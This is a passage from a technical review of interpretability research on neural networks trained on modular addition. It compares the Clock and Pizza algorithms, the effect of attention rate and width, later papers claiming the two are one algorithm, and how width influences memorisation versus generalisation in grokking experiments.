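If the changeover keeps moving to higher attention rates as width grows, sufficiently wide networks should learn Pizza even with ordinary attention (α = 1). Zhong and colleagues tested this at width 1,024, twice the largest width in their sweep, and "after several tries" found a circular network that met their definition of Pizza. Its distance irrelevance was 0.156 and its gradient symmetricity was 0.995, close to the 0.17 and 0.994 of the constant-attention network they had analyzed in detail.

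This is good evidence that full attention doesn't prevent Pizza. It is much weaker evidence for the boundary, which predicts that Pizza is the usual result at this width. We'd need to know how many attempts it took and how many of the other networks were Clock or non-circular. It would also help to know whether as many attempts at width 128 would have produced a Pizza network. One success after several tries could happen if Pizza is common at width 1,024, or if it is fairly rare at every width.

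The example has one advantage over the main sweep because it uses α = 1, where the constant matrix J has no effect. The result therefore can't be a side effect of how Zhong and colleagues mixed J in.

### The size of the attention weights changes too

The learned weights in each row sum to 1, but the constant weights in J sum to 2 because there are two tokens and every entry of J is 1. The total weight is therefore 2 − α, which falls from 2 to 1 as the attention rate rises. So α changes the scale of the attention layer's output as well as how much it depends on the inputs.

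An averaging design, with ½ in every entry of the matrix, would have kept the total at 1. The formula for a head's output shows that a network with attention rate α in Zhong and colleagues' design has the same attention output as one with attention rate α/(2 − α) in the averaging design, if V is 2 − α times as large in the averaging network.

| Attention rate in the experiment | Total attention weight | Equivalent rate with constant weights of ½ |
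|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An attention rate of 0.5 is therefore effectively less than halfway to ordinary attention. This doesn't undermine the basic result, because a higher α still means relatively more input-dependent attention. But a boundary that is straight under one choice of J would be curved under the other, so the boundary's near-linearity may depend as much on the choice of J as on the networks.

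The difference in scale could have its own effect. At α = 0 a head gets the full sum of the embeddings, but at α = 1 a head with equal attention gets half of it and needs a V twice as large to compensate. Weight decay penalises the larger V, so Pizza becomes somewhat harder to maintain as α rises, while Clock becomes easier. Both effects favour the pattern that Zhong and colleagues found. Repeating the sweep with constant attention weights of ½ would separate the two effects.

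### Three changes to the set-up

Zhong and colleagues repeated the one-layer experiment with three modifications, made one at a time. They report very similar results in each case, including both algorithms and the transition between them.

One modification replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape. This is a useful check because Pizza relies on absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute exactly but two GeLU units can't. GeLU(x) + GeLU(−x) is a rounded version of |x|, close to it except near zero, and this approximation is evidently good enough for Pizza.

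Another modification gave the two inputs different embeddings, so that the number 8, for example, had one representation as the first input and another as the second. The two sets of embeddings still often lined up, in both Clock and Pizza networks. In one Pizza network, the alignment was slightly off. The scores of the correct answers still depended on the difference between the inputs, but the whole pattern had shifted by 10 places.

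The remaining modification added an equals sign after the two numbers, as in the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied. This removes an oddity of the main design, in which b has a direct route to the output that bypasses attention and a doesn't. With an equals sign at the end, neither number does. But the change makes the problem of scale worse, because the total attention weight now falls from 3 to 1 if the constant matrix still consists of ones.

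Zhong and colleagues filtered non-circular networks out of their main analysis. Their results for separate embeddings or an equals sign include such networks, because their measure of circularity no longer applied in those experiments.

### The missing networks

The main diagram includes only runs that passed two filters, and both affect what it can show.

The diagram includes only networks that reached 100% accuracy on the held-back pairs by the end of training, which excludes networks that just memorised the training pairs. Zhong and colleagues say that most runs met this requirement.

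This filter may also exclude Pizza networks more often than Clock networks. Pizza, unlike Clock, is systematically weaker on nearly opposite numbers, so an imperfect Pizza network tends to get a few particular pairs wrong. Without its accompanying circles, for example, the dissected Pizza network got about ten of the 3,481 pairs wrong. A network that finished training with that many errors would probably have made at least one on the held-back 20% and been excluded. We don't know how many runs this affected or whether they were concentrated in one part of the diagram.

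The circularity filter removed far more networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, so the diagram omits nearly two-thirds of them. The shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% for two, three and four layers. The experiments with deeper networks therefore provide little evidence about whether such networks learn Clock or Pizza, because about nine in ten counted as neither.

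Zhong and colleagues show two examples of non-circular embeddings. In one, the main principal component forms a line once the numbers are in a suitable order. In the other, the embeddings trace a three-dimensional curve like a Lissajous figure, the looping pattern made by combining waves of different frequencies. These networks add perfectly, but Zhong and colleagues leave explaining how to later work.

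Some of the excluded networks may be closer to Clock or Pizza than their label suggests. The cut-off for circularity is strict, at 0.995, and the measure assumes that each of the first four principal components follows a single wave. If an embedding contains two perfect circles of the same size, its principal components aren't unique and each can be a mixture of both waves, so the embedding could fail the test. This possibility follows from the definition, but finding out how often it happens would require a different measure, such as one that detects frequencies directly.

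Zhong and colleagues saw non-circular networks particularly at low attention rates, so the filter matters more than it would if those networks were spread evenly. The finding that low attention rates produce pizza therefore applies only to the circular networks trained at those rates. When the researchers plotted all the one-layer networks, including the non-circular ones, the results were noisier.

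### Sharp or continuous?

The introduction to *The Clock and the Pizza* describes "sharp" transitions between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Later in the published version, Zhong and colleagues call the change continuous and suggest that some networks may lie between the two, with some principal components acting as Clock and others as Pizza.

These descriptions are compatible only if "sharp" is meant in a fairly weak sense. The change could be continuous because every network uses one algorithm or the other and the share of Clock networks rises gradually with α, or because individual networks near the boundary use a blend. Most circular networks scored low on one of the two measurements, which is consistent with most of them using a single algorithm. But a middling distance irrelevance could come from either a blend or an untidy Clock, so it isn't enough to identify what networks near the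 boundary are doing. Isolating their circles one at a time would be more informative, because in a hybrid some circles should fail for nearly opposite numbers while others work equally well at every difference.

Later work found other kinds of mixtures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention both contain Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like interactions later in the network. *On the geometry and topology of representations* adds that, with fully learned attention, some first-layer units respond to both a Clock-like and a Pizza-like term at the same frequency. If so, a single circle mixes the two, and classifying each circle as a Clock or a Pizza would miss this.

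The position of the boundary may also depend partly on when training stopped. The sweep classifies networks only after 20,000 epochs, and a network near the boundary that counts as Pizza at that point might have become a Clock with more training. A network with full attention had looked like Pizza early in training before the pattern faded, though it may only have resembled a Pizza, since the components that Zhong and colleagues isolated did not necessarily form circles.

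There is good evidence that the most common solution among circular networks changes with the attention rate, and reasonable evidence that width affects the attention rate at which this happens. It is much less clear whether the change is abrupt. The boundary marks where one solution becomes more common than the other, and it can be drawn even if the change is gradual.

### Later work at the two ends

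No later study appears to have repeated the sweep with attention rates between 0 and 1. Computing time shouldn't be an obstacle, since the whole original project took the equivalent of 226 days on a single V100 graphics processor, and Zhong and colleagues expected a replication to need significantly less.

Some later studies used only constant attention, which is one end of the range. These include the work of Yip and colleagues and *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), which fixed the embedding length at 2 so that each number was a point on a plane.

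*On the geometry and topology of representations* comes closest to a replication. It compares hundreds of networks at α = 0 and α = 1 but tests no values in between. It also calculates gradient symmetricity from all 59³ combinations of inputs and answers, whereas Zhong and colleagues sampled 100. The two kinds of network overlapped substantially on both measurements, so neither measurement can always be used to distinguish them.

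Networks with constant and learned attention, the two ends of the attention range, still differed on average, but the size of the difference depended on the measurement. The paper uses maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The distance was 0.77 for gradient symmetricity but only 0.21 for distance irrelevance, the measurement that Zhong and colleagues considered decisive for Pizza. On the same two measurements, networks without attention that added their embeddings differed from those that joined them by 1.38 and 1.25, respectively.

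This weakens the case for a clean boundary but doesn't directly contradict it, because the training conditions were very different. The networks learned from 90% of the pairs with a different optimiser, Adam, and the learned-attention networks had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the constant-attention ones. Width could also matter. The embedding length was 128, but the paper gives the size of the hidden layer as 1,024 units in one place and 512 in another. If 1,024 is right, the hidden layer was twice as wide relative to the embeddings as in Zhong and colleagues' networks. On their explanation, this would favour Pizza even with full attention, so we'd expect some overlap between the two ends.

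## Re-examining the trained networks: one algorithm or two?

Networks with constant attention and networks with fully learned attention might overlap because they learned the same algorithm. Two papers from 2025 argue versions of this. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, accept that Clock and Pizza circuits differ in their details but argue that both follow the same broader strategy. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, by some of the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that both kinds of network run the same algorithm on equivalent internal representations.

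Peer review doesn't settle the disagreement, because papers on both sides passed it. NeurIPS accepted *The Clock and the Pizza* in 2023, and the papers that dispute it were accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026.

### Units that prefer a pair of numbers

Both papers describe the hidden units of the feed-forward layer with a model they call the simple neuron. Before the ReLU, a simple neuron has the value

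cos(θa + φL) + cos(θb + φR)

where θa and θb are the angles of the two inputs on one circle, and φL and φR are the unit's phases for the left and right input. The phases determine which number the unit prefers in each position. The unit then supports the sum of its two preferred numbers more strongly than any other answer. On a twelve-hour clock face, a unit that prefers 8 on the left and 6 on the right supports the answer 2, and so does a unit that prefers 7 in both positions.

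When the phases are equal (φL = φR = φ), the value becomes

2 · cos((θa − θb)/2) · cos((θa + θb)/2 + φ)

This is twice the midpoint's coordinate in one particular direction, so a simple neuron with equal phases is a Pizza unit. It also has Pizza's weakness on pairs of opposite numbers, such as 4 and 10, which add up to 2. The equal-phase units that most strongly support 2 respond most to either 1 twice or 7 twice, and both kinds have a value of exactly zero for 4 and 10. A unit would need unequal phases to respond at full strength to 4 on the left and 10 on the right.

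Suppose a network has many simple neurons with the same frequency. Each pair of inputs gives every unit a value, and we can treat the list of values as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. *On the geometry and topology of representations* proves what shape these points form:

- If every unit has equal phases, all the values depend on just two numbers, cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb. These are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so the points lie on a flat disc, with opposite numbers at its centre.
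- If the two phases are independent, the values depend on four numbers: cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. The points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and every pair has its own place.

If attention had already added the angles, as in Clock, the units would have values like cos(θa + θb + φ). Pairs with the same sum would then share a point, and the points would form a circle. No choice of phases makes simple neurons do this, because changing a has the same effect on a simple neuron whatever b is, whereas its effect on cos(θa + θb + φ) depends on b. The model therefore excludes a Clock at this layer by assumption, so any evidence against Clock has to come from how well the model fits trained networks.

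### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues call the shared strategy the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, we can add 50 and 51 modulo 91 by using the factors of 91, which are 7 and 13:

1. Divided by 7, the inputs leave remainders 1 and 2, so the answer leaves 3. The candidates are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on.
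2. Divided by 13, the inputs leave remainders 11 and 12. These add up to 23, so the answer leaves 10. The candidates are 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on.
3. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10, so that is the answer.

A network can represent such lists with waves. When the modulus is 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every seven numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder modulo 7.

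A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use, so the approximate version works with looser lists, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. On the circle with frequency 44, neighbouring numbers differ by 4. If the correct answer is 34, then 30 and 38 also score high on this circle, and 26 and 42 score slightly lower. On the circle with frequency 17, neighbours differ by 7, so 27 and 41 score well. On the circle with frequency 3, they differ by 20, so 14 and 54 score well. The network adds the scores from the three circles and chooses the number with the highest total, which is 34 because only 34 scores very high on all three.

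This is a good description of how networks combine circles, but it doesn't contradict the 2023 paper. Zhong and colleagues had already observed that networks correct the errors of one circle by using several. Clock and Pizza differ at an earlier step, when the network computes the scores on each circle, and the approximate theorem doesn't specify how that step is done. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare the two circuits to two implementations of breadth-first search (a standard procedure for exploring a graph) that follow the same plan but might store their data differently.

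The strategy leads to the testable prediction that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of the modulus p. In one version of the calculation, a network with more than ln p randomly chosen frequencies (about 4.1 for p = 59) has at least an even chance of a reasonable gap between the correct answer and all the others. This is a rough estimate because the derivation relies on several approximations.

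McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with constant and learned attention on moduli from 7 to 4,013 and found that logarithmic curves fitted the number of frequencies well. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report almost the same curve for both kinds of attention. This similarity is weak evidence of whether the networks used Clock or Pizza, because any network that adds up scores from several circles needs enough circles to separate the correct answer from the rest, however it calculates each circle's scores.

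McCracken and colleagues also looked at which frequencies networks learn, but this evidence is harder to interpret. With modulus 66, networks more often learned frequencies that give exact lists of remainders. The paper calls this strong evidence for its theory because it suggests that networks tend toward something like the ordinary theorem. In 100,000 attention-free networks with modulus 91, those frequencies were no more common than others. The paper calls this strong evidence too, because it suggests that networks treat prime and composite moduli in the same way. If opposite results both count as support, neither result supports the theory very much.

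### Inside the trained networks

The stronger claim depends on what the first feed-forward layer contains. *On the geometry and topology of representations* examines the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published, grouping its units by frequency. Within each group, the units' values form a disc, and two principal components account for over 99% of their variance.

This rules out an evenly spread torus, because two components would account for only about half of its variance. The percentage can't rule out a Clock, since a circle also lies in a plane. The disc shape is better evidence against a Clock, which would put all pairs with the same sum in the same place. On a disc, the distance of these pairs from the centre varies with the difference between the inputs, as it does for midpoints.

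McCracken and colleagues tested the simple-neuron model more directly by replacing every first-layer unit with its fitted formula and measuring the network's accuracy. They repeated this for transformers with constant and learned attention, using ten seeds at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. For most combinations, none of the ten networks lost any accuracy.

In transformers with more than one layer, the fits after the first layer had to include second-order waves such as cos(θa + θb + φ), which Clock uses. Attention-free networks kept their accuracy with only first-order waves in every layer.

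Nanda and colleagues reported second-order fits for all the units in their one-layer transformer, which seems to conflict with these results. Part of the disagreement could come from whether the researchers measured the units before or after the ReLU. A ReLU turns a first-order wave into a mixture that includes second-order waves, so the same unit can look first-order before the ReLU and second-order after it.

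One of McCracken and colleagues' comparisons is much weaker. They plot one unit each from the published Clock network, the published Pizza network and an attention-free network, varying a while keeping b fixed at 5, and the three waves look alike. But with b fixed, both cos θa + cos θb and cos(θa + θb) are cosine waves in a, so the curves would look alike even if the units worked differently.

### Comparing hundreds of networks

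The main comparison in *On the geometry and topology of representations* covers four designs, each with one hidden layer: transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, attention-free networks that add the two embeddings, and attention-free networks that join them end to end. According to the appendix, the researchers trained 703 networks of each design.

The researchers recorded which pair of inputs gave each unit its highest value. If a unit has equal phases, the two inputs in this pair are the same number. In both kinds of transformer, most units had their highest value at or near such pairs, with slightly more spread under learned attention. In networks that joined their embeddings, the preferred pairs were spread across the whole table of possible inputs.

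The paper compares the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, the same measure of distance between distributions that it applies to gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance:

| Designs compared | Preferred pairs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
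| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and joined embeddings | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Learned attention and joined embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Added and joined embeddings | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The figures for preferred pairs come from the appendix, which gives 0.0338 for the distance between constant and learned attention. The main text gives 0.0237 for the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, the two kinds of transformer are closer to each other than any other two designs are.

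This is good evidence that their units have similar phases, but preferred pairs are a poor way to detect a Clock. If an equal-phase unit has the value cos θa + cos θb, adding a second-order term, cos(θa + θb), leaves its highest value at the same pair. The measurement therefore doesn't change, even though the unit now does part of Clock's multiplication. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that some units under learned attention have such a term.

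The researchers also compared the shapes using Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape. A disc has no loops, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops and a hollow. They trained 100 networks of each design with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the networks that add embeddings mostly formed discs, while networks that join embeddings formed tori. From the second layer on, the networks that had formed discs formed a mixture of discs and circles, with fewer discs under learned attention than under constant attention. The networks that had formed tori formed circles.

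Betti numbers ignore distances, so they can't distinguish a thin ring from a thick one, since both have one loop. This is a serious limitation here because the ring's thickness is what separates the two algorithms. In an ideal Clock, the scores on one circle form a ring with no thickness, because the difference between the inputs doesn't matter. In an ideal Pizza, pairs of nearly opposite numbers end up close to the centre, so the ring is so thick that it almost fills in.

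Plots of the scores are more informative. They show thick rings for both kinds of transformer, so the scores depend on the difference between the inputs even when attention is learned. This supports the 2025 papers' view that networks with learned attention are not pure Clocks.

### What the 2023 measurements detect

*On the geometry and topology of representations* concludes that the two kinds of transformer are very close under every measurement. This is hard to reconcile with the distance of 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which its own table labels a very strong difference.

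The paper also makes a more useful suggestion, which is that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance both respond to whether the units have equal phases. The simple-neuron formula shows why this is plausible. Suppose a network has many equally weighted units on one circle, with their preferred sums spread evenly round it. The score of the correct answer is then proportional to

average of |cos((θa − θb + ε)/2)|

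where ε = φL − φR is the difference between a unit's phases, and the average runs over all the units.

| Phase differences | Two identical inputs | Two opposite inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | 1 | 0 |
| Spread evenly up to 60° either way | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Spread evenly over a full turn | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These values come from the formula, not from measurements. Equal phases give a Pizza logit. When the phase differences are spread over the full turn, the score no longer depends on the difference between the inputs, which gives a Clock logit. The network can produce this Clock logit using only ReLU units with varied phases, without multiplication.

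The attention-free networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* joined their embeddings, which is the design that learns independent phases. This probably explains why the Clock formula fitted them fairly well.

It also suggests a different interpretation of the 2023 boundary. Constant attention makes unequal phases harder to learn, but a network can still learn them because the second input has a direct connection past the attention layer. Raising the attention rate might let the phases become gradually more unequal, which would reduce Pizza's dependence on the difference between the inputs. The boundary would then be where the phases differ enough to cross the researchers' cut-offs. Attention would still cause the boundary, but the networks would not be switching from one mechanism to another.

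However, something besides phases probably affects the gradients too. The two kinds of transformer have very similar preferred pairs but very different gradient symmetricity. Distances on different measurements aren't strictly comparable, but this gap is large. Input-dependent attention is the obvious candidate. Changing an embedding slightly also changes the attention weights, which can make the two gradients differ even when the units form the same disc on the actual inputs.

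### When do two algorithms count as one?

Whether the 2023 paper found a transition between algorithms depends partly on what we mean by "the same algorithm". If two networks use the same algorithm whenever they give the same answers, then all the accurate networks use one algorithm and there was no transition. This standard is too weak to be useful, since a complete lookup table would count as the same algorithm too.

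Zhong and colleagues used a stricter standard based on the scores. They proved that any symmetric combination of cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb contains the factor cos((θa − θb)/2), so many different circuits produce scores that depend on the difference between the inputs in the same way. They defined Pizza by this pattern, whatever circuit produced it. By this standard, the transition is real, because the pattern becomes less common as the attention rate rises.

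However, scores can be misleading about how a network computes its answer. Yip and colleagues' main network averaged points and doubled angles, but its scores looked like a Clock's. Scores may also be misleading for the networks that join their embeddings, since these networks can produce Clock scores without multiplying.

We could instead compare the shapes of the networks' internal representations. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations* that Clock and Pizza circuits have equivalent topology and geometry, and are therefore equivalent representations. If so, the transition between the two circuits changes only how thick the rings are.

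The 2025 papers apply this standard too generously. *On the geometry and topology of representations* places the disc and the torus in the same family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But this projection loses information, because opposite numbers that have separate places on the torus all fall at the centre of the disc. Treating this loss as unimportant leaves out the main reason for distinguishing Pizza from Clock.

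The most useful standard for studying architecture is causal, based on which steps the network relies on and what goes wrong if we change them. When Zhong and colleagues left their two networks with one circle each, the constant-attention network failed on nearly opposite numbers and the learned-attention network did not. So the two networks work differently, even if both have discs in the first layer.

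McCracken and colleagues' replacement test is also causal, but it doesn't show what attention contributes. They replaced the values of units after attention had acted on the inputs, so the fits would include attention's effects. A more informative test would take a trained network with learned attention and fix its attention weights at their average values. If the network's scores barely changed, it would be a Pizza that hardly uses its attention. If it began to fail on nearly opposite numbers, attention must have been correcting for them.

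By this standard, the 2023 transition is probably a change in how networks compute, but "Clock" is a misleading name for the networks at high attention rates. They seem to average points much as Pizza networks do, and to use attention to reduce the weakness that averaging causes.

The disagreement with the more cautious 2025 paper is then smaller than it looks. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues discuss the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate what problem a system solves, how it solves it and how it physically carries out the steps. They place their shared solution at the first level, so Clock and Pizza could still be different ways of solving the same problem.

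### The boundary and the effect of width

Neither 2025 paper tried attention rates between 0 and 1, so neither tested the boundary or its shift with width. *On the geometry and topology of representations* updated the weights after every 59 pairs, whereas Zhong and colleagues used the whole training set for every update in 2023. The 2025 paper also used lighter weight decay, which might have left constant-attention networks with more of the parts that compensate for opposite numbers. Those networks would then look more like Clocks, which could explain some of the overlap in distance irrelevance.

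McCracken and colleagues did vary width in a separate experiment, which is relevant to the 2023 explanation. They kept the embedding length at 128 and widened only the feed-forward layer, from 512 units to about 16,000, using 500 networks for each design and width. In the narrower layers, many units had a weaker secondary frequency besides their main one. Secondary frequencies became less common as the layer widened, with both constant and learned attention, so the simple-neuron model fitted wider layers better.

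In Yip and colleagues' main network, a secondary frequency compensated for opposite numbers. If the secondary frequencies in McCracken and colleagues' networks have the same function, a wider feed-forward layer should make scores more Pizza-like, which is the direction Zhong and colleagues reported. But simple neurons can also have unequal phases, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the secondary frequencies have this function. The experiment would also need to measure distance irrelevance at each width.

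McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for the non-circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues excluded. They trained an attention-free network with modulus 91 and found the frequency of each principal component. Plotting two components with the same frequency produced a circle, while plotting two with different frequencies, such as 35 and 8, produced a looping Lissajous figure like one of those Zhong and colleagues saw in 2023.

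This explains the looping shapes, but not why two-thirds of the one-layer transformers failed the 2023 test for circularity. That test checks each component separately, so a network whose components were all pure waves would pass even if the waves had different frequencies. The networks that failed must have had components that mixed several waves or weren't wave-like at all. They might still fit the simple-neuron model, but one example isn't enough to tell how many do.

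McCracken and colleagues found a much larger difference between learned solutions than the one between constant and learned attention. Attention-free networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned about as many frequencies as the modulus allows (29 to 33 for moduli from 59 to 66). With trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer, they learned far fewer. McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Even if Clock and Pizza turn out to be versions of one algorithm, a small change in architecture can still affect which solution a network learns.

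## Does width decide whether a network memorises or generalises? Sweeps on arithmetic tasks

Clock and Pizza networks both generalise, so comparing them can't show whether width makes a network more likely to memorise. Other experiments test this by training networks of different widths on part of an addition or division table and checking whether they can fill in the rest.

In these experiments, width decides the outcome mainly when a network is barely large enough for the task or has barely enough data. Otherwise it mostly affects how soon the network generalises and whether it memorises first.

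### A sweep of 384 configurations

Kataria varied width together with three other control parameters. His attention-free networks join two learned embeddings end to end and pass them through two hidden layers. A single width, H, sets the length of each embedding and the number of units in each hidden layer, so the sweep can't separate their effects.

He used two tasks (addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97), three widths, and four values each for the learning rate, the weight decay and the share of pairs used for training. This makes 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 384 configurations. Of these, 28 broke down during training, and 297 of the remaining 356 reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs within the limit of 150,000 steps. Kataria fitted a formula to the 297 successful runs:

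T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

where T is the number of steps before the network generalises, D is the share of pairs used for training, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. All the exponents are negative, so raising any of the four makes generalisation come sooner. The speed-ups below follow from the exponents.

| Control parameter | Range tested | Exponent | Speed-up from doubling | Speed-up over the whole range |
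|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 128 to 512 | −0.27 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Share of pairs used for training | 0.3 to 0.97 | −2.04 | 4.1 times | 11 times |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.50 | 1.4 times | 5.5 times |
| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | −0.64 | 1.6 times | 9 times |

By this formula, we could halve the time to generalisation with 41% more data or a network about 13 times as wide. A wider network needs fewer steps but much more computation per step. Kataria estimates that total computation grows as H^1.73, so doubling the width multiplies it by about 3.3.

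The width exponent is the least certain of the four. Its standard error is 0.10, so doubling the width could plausibly speed up generalisation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.4. When Kataria required 99% accuracy on unseen pairs instead of 95%, the exponent shrank to −0.19. He also added terms to the formula for how the control parameters interact, then tested it by leaving out one width at a time and predicting its runs from the others. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.43, about as large as the effect of going from 128 units to 512.

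Three widths are also too few to show that the relationship is a power law. For example, width might help up to 256 units and have no effect beyond that.

Kataria's account of how width interacts with the other settings is also unreliable, because it contradicts the signs of his own coefficients. He writes that wider networks benefit more from a high learning rate and are less sensitive to weight decay. But the coefficient for width and learning rate is +0.35, which means a high learning rate helps wide networks less, and the coefficient for width and weight decay is −0.23, which means weight decay helps them more.

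To test the effect of the seed, Kataria reran ten configurations with five seeds each, and reports that the time to generalisation varied by 8% in the median configuration and 18% at most. However, his table shows 68% variation in one configuration, where one of the five seeds never generalised. That configuration had the widest network, 97% of the data and the strongest weight decay, settings for which his formula predicts some of the fastest generalisation. Some of the failures in the main sweep could therefore be due to chance, even far from the boundary he describes.

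### A boundary or a deadline?

Fewer than 60% of Kataria's runs generalised with a weight decay of 0.1, but nearly all did with 1.0 or more. He conjectures that the memorising solution is stable below a weight decay of about 1.0, so a network that has memorised its training data stays that way however long it trains.

Kataria's own runs give some reason to doubt this. Several of the configurations he repeated had a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3, and all five seeds generalised. A low decay therefore doesn't prevent generalisation, and many of the runs he counts as failures may only have been slow. One of the repeated configurations, with a decay of 0.1, half the data and a learning rate of 0.003, took about 13,000 steps to generalise. If we reduce the data to 30% and the learning rate to 0.001, his formula predicts about 64,000 steps. That is within the limit of 150,000, but his predictions are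 wrong by a factor of 2.5 or more about one time in ten, and an underestimate that large would push such a run past the limit.

Varma and colleagues' work also suggests that these runs were slow, since the critical dataset size in their theory doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay. When they took networks that had already generalised and continued training them on smaller subsets of the data, test accuracy dropped sharply at almost exactly the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried.

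Varma and colleagues estimate that the critical training set size for addition modulo 113 is somewhat below 1,500 pairs. Kataria's smallest training set for the same task had about 3,800. If a similar threshold applies to his networks, they should eventually learn the rule in all his addition runs. This isn't certain, because Varma and colleagues used one-layer transformers and Kataria's networks have no attention. Training the failed configurations for ten times as long would be a simple way to test this.

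A network can move from memorising to generalising while its training error barely changes. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with a hidden layer of 512 units on addition modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, the training error (cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the network is) varied by less than 8%, and the networks kept getting every training pair right. Over the same steps, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%. The training rule was unusual in that it moved the weights by a fixed distance however small the gradient was. Still, an experimenter who stopped at step 4,500 because nothing seemed to be changing would have recorded all 20 networks as memorising.

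Kataria found the boundary in the same place at all three widths. This is weak evidence that width doesn't move it, because his grid of weight decays is coarse. If the boundary scaled with the square root of the width, for instance, it would shift by only a factor of two between 128 and 512 units, which his grid could easily miss.

### Does a wider network need more data or less?

In the best-known test of width's effect, wider networks had a lower critical dataset size, meaning that they stopped memorising at a smaller training set. One might expect the reverse, because a wider network has room for a larger table.

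Varma and colleagues confirmed by measurement that the table needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the rule doesn't. They measured the table in networks that could only memorise, because they were trained on random answers, and the rule in networks trained on large datasets, where they checked that over 95% of the output came from the expected wave-like components. They varied the seed, the weight decay and the amount of data in these measurements, but not the width.

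In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, varying the hidden size (normally the length of the vector that represents each token) and using 11 seeds for each combination of hidden size and dataset size. Networks with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000 training pairs to get nearly all the unseen pairs right, while those with a hidden size of 64 needed about 3,000.

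To illustrate how this can happen, suppose that the rule has a fixed penalty, that the table has a penalty for each training pair, and that training ends with whichever has the lower total penalty. The penalties are invented, and chosen so that the first two thresholds match those of Huang and colleagues.

| Network | Cost of the rule | Cost of the table per pair | Pairs at which the costs are equal |
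|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size 32 | 400 | 0.10 | 4,000 |
| Hidden size 64 | 240 | 0.08 | 3,000 |
| Hidden size 64, with a cheaper table | 240 | 0.05 | 4,800 |

With 3,500 training pairs, the lookup table requires 350 in the narrow network and the rule requires 400, so the network memorises. In the wider network, the table requires 280 and the rule 240, so the network generalises. Both requirements fall with width in this example, but the rule's falls more. If the table's fell more, as in the last row, the wider network would need more data than the narrow one to generalise. The efficiency theory is compatible with either result, so experiments are needed to find out which one occurs.

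The rule might gain more from width, plausibly because its errors average out over more units. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact recipe for modular addition in a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Each unit contributes a useful wave and several unwanted ones. With random phases, the unwanted waves approximately cancel, leaving an error that shrinks as 1/√N for N units. A layer of 500 units therefore has about a third of the error of a layer of 50. In a narrow network this averaging is too weak to rely on, so the units must be arranged more carefully or the weights must be larger to separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

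Some networks are too narrow to apply the rule well. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) tested nine hidden widths from 16 to 512 in ReLU networks without attention. Networks with widths up to 128 never reached near-perfect accuracy, while those with widths of 192 and above exceeded 99% on all three seeds. The researchers also extracted simplified models from each network's weights just after it had fitted its training data. At every width, these models were much more accurate than the networks they came from, so even the narrow networks seem to have learned part of the rule without being able to use it properly.

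Increasing width can first reduce generalisation and then improve it. When Huang and colleagues used only 2,600 training pairs, the narrowest networks generalised a little. They couldn't memorise all the pairs, so they could only reduce their training error further by learning some of the rule. Networks with hidden sizes from 24 to 40 could memorise all the pairs, and they got almost no unseen pairs right. Even wider networks partially generalised. With 4,000 or 5,000 training pairs, the dip disappeared and test accuracy rose with width.

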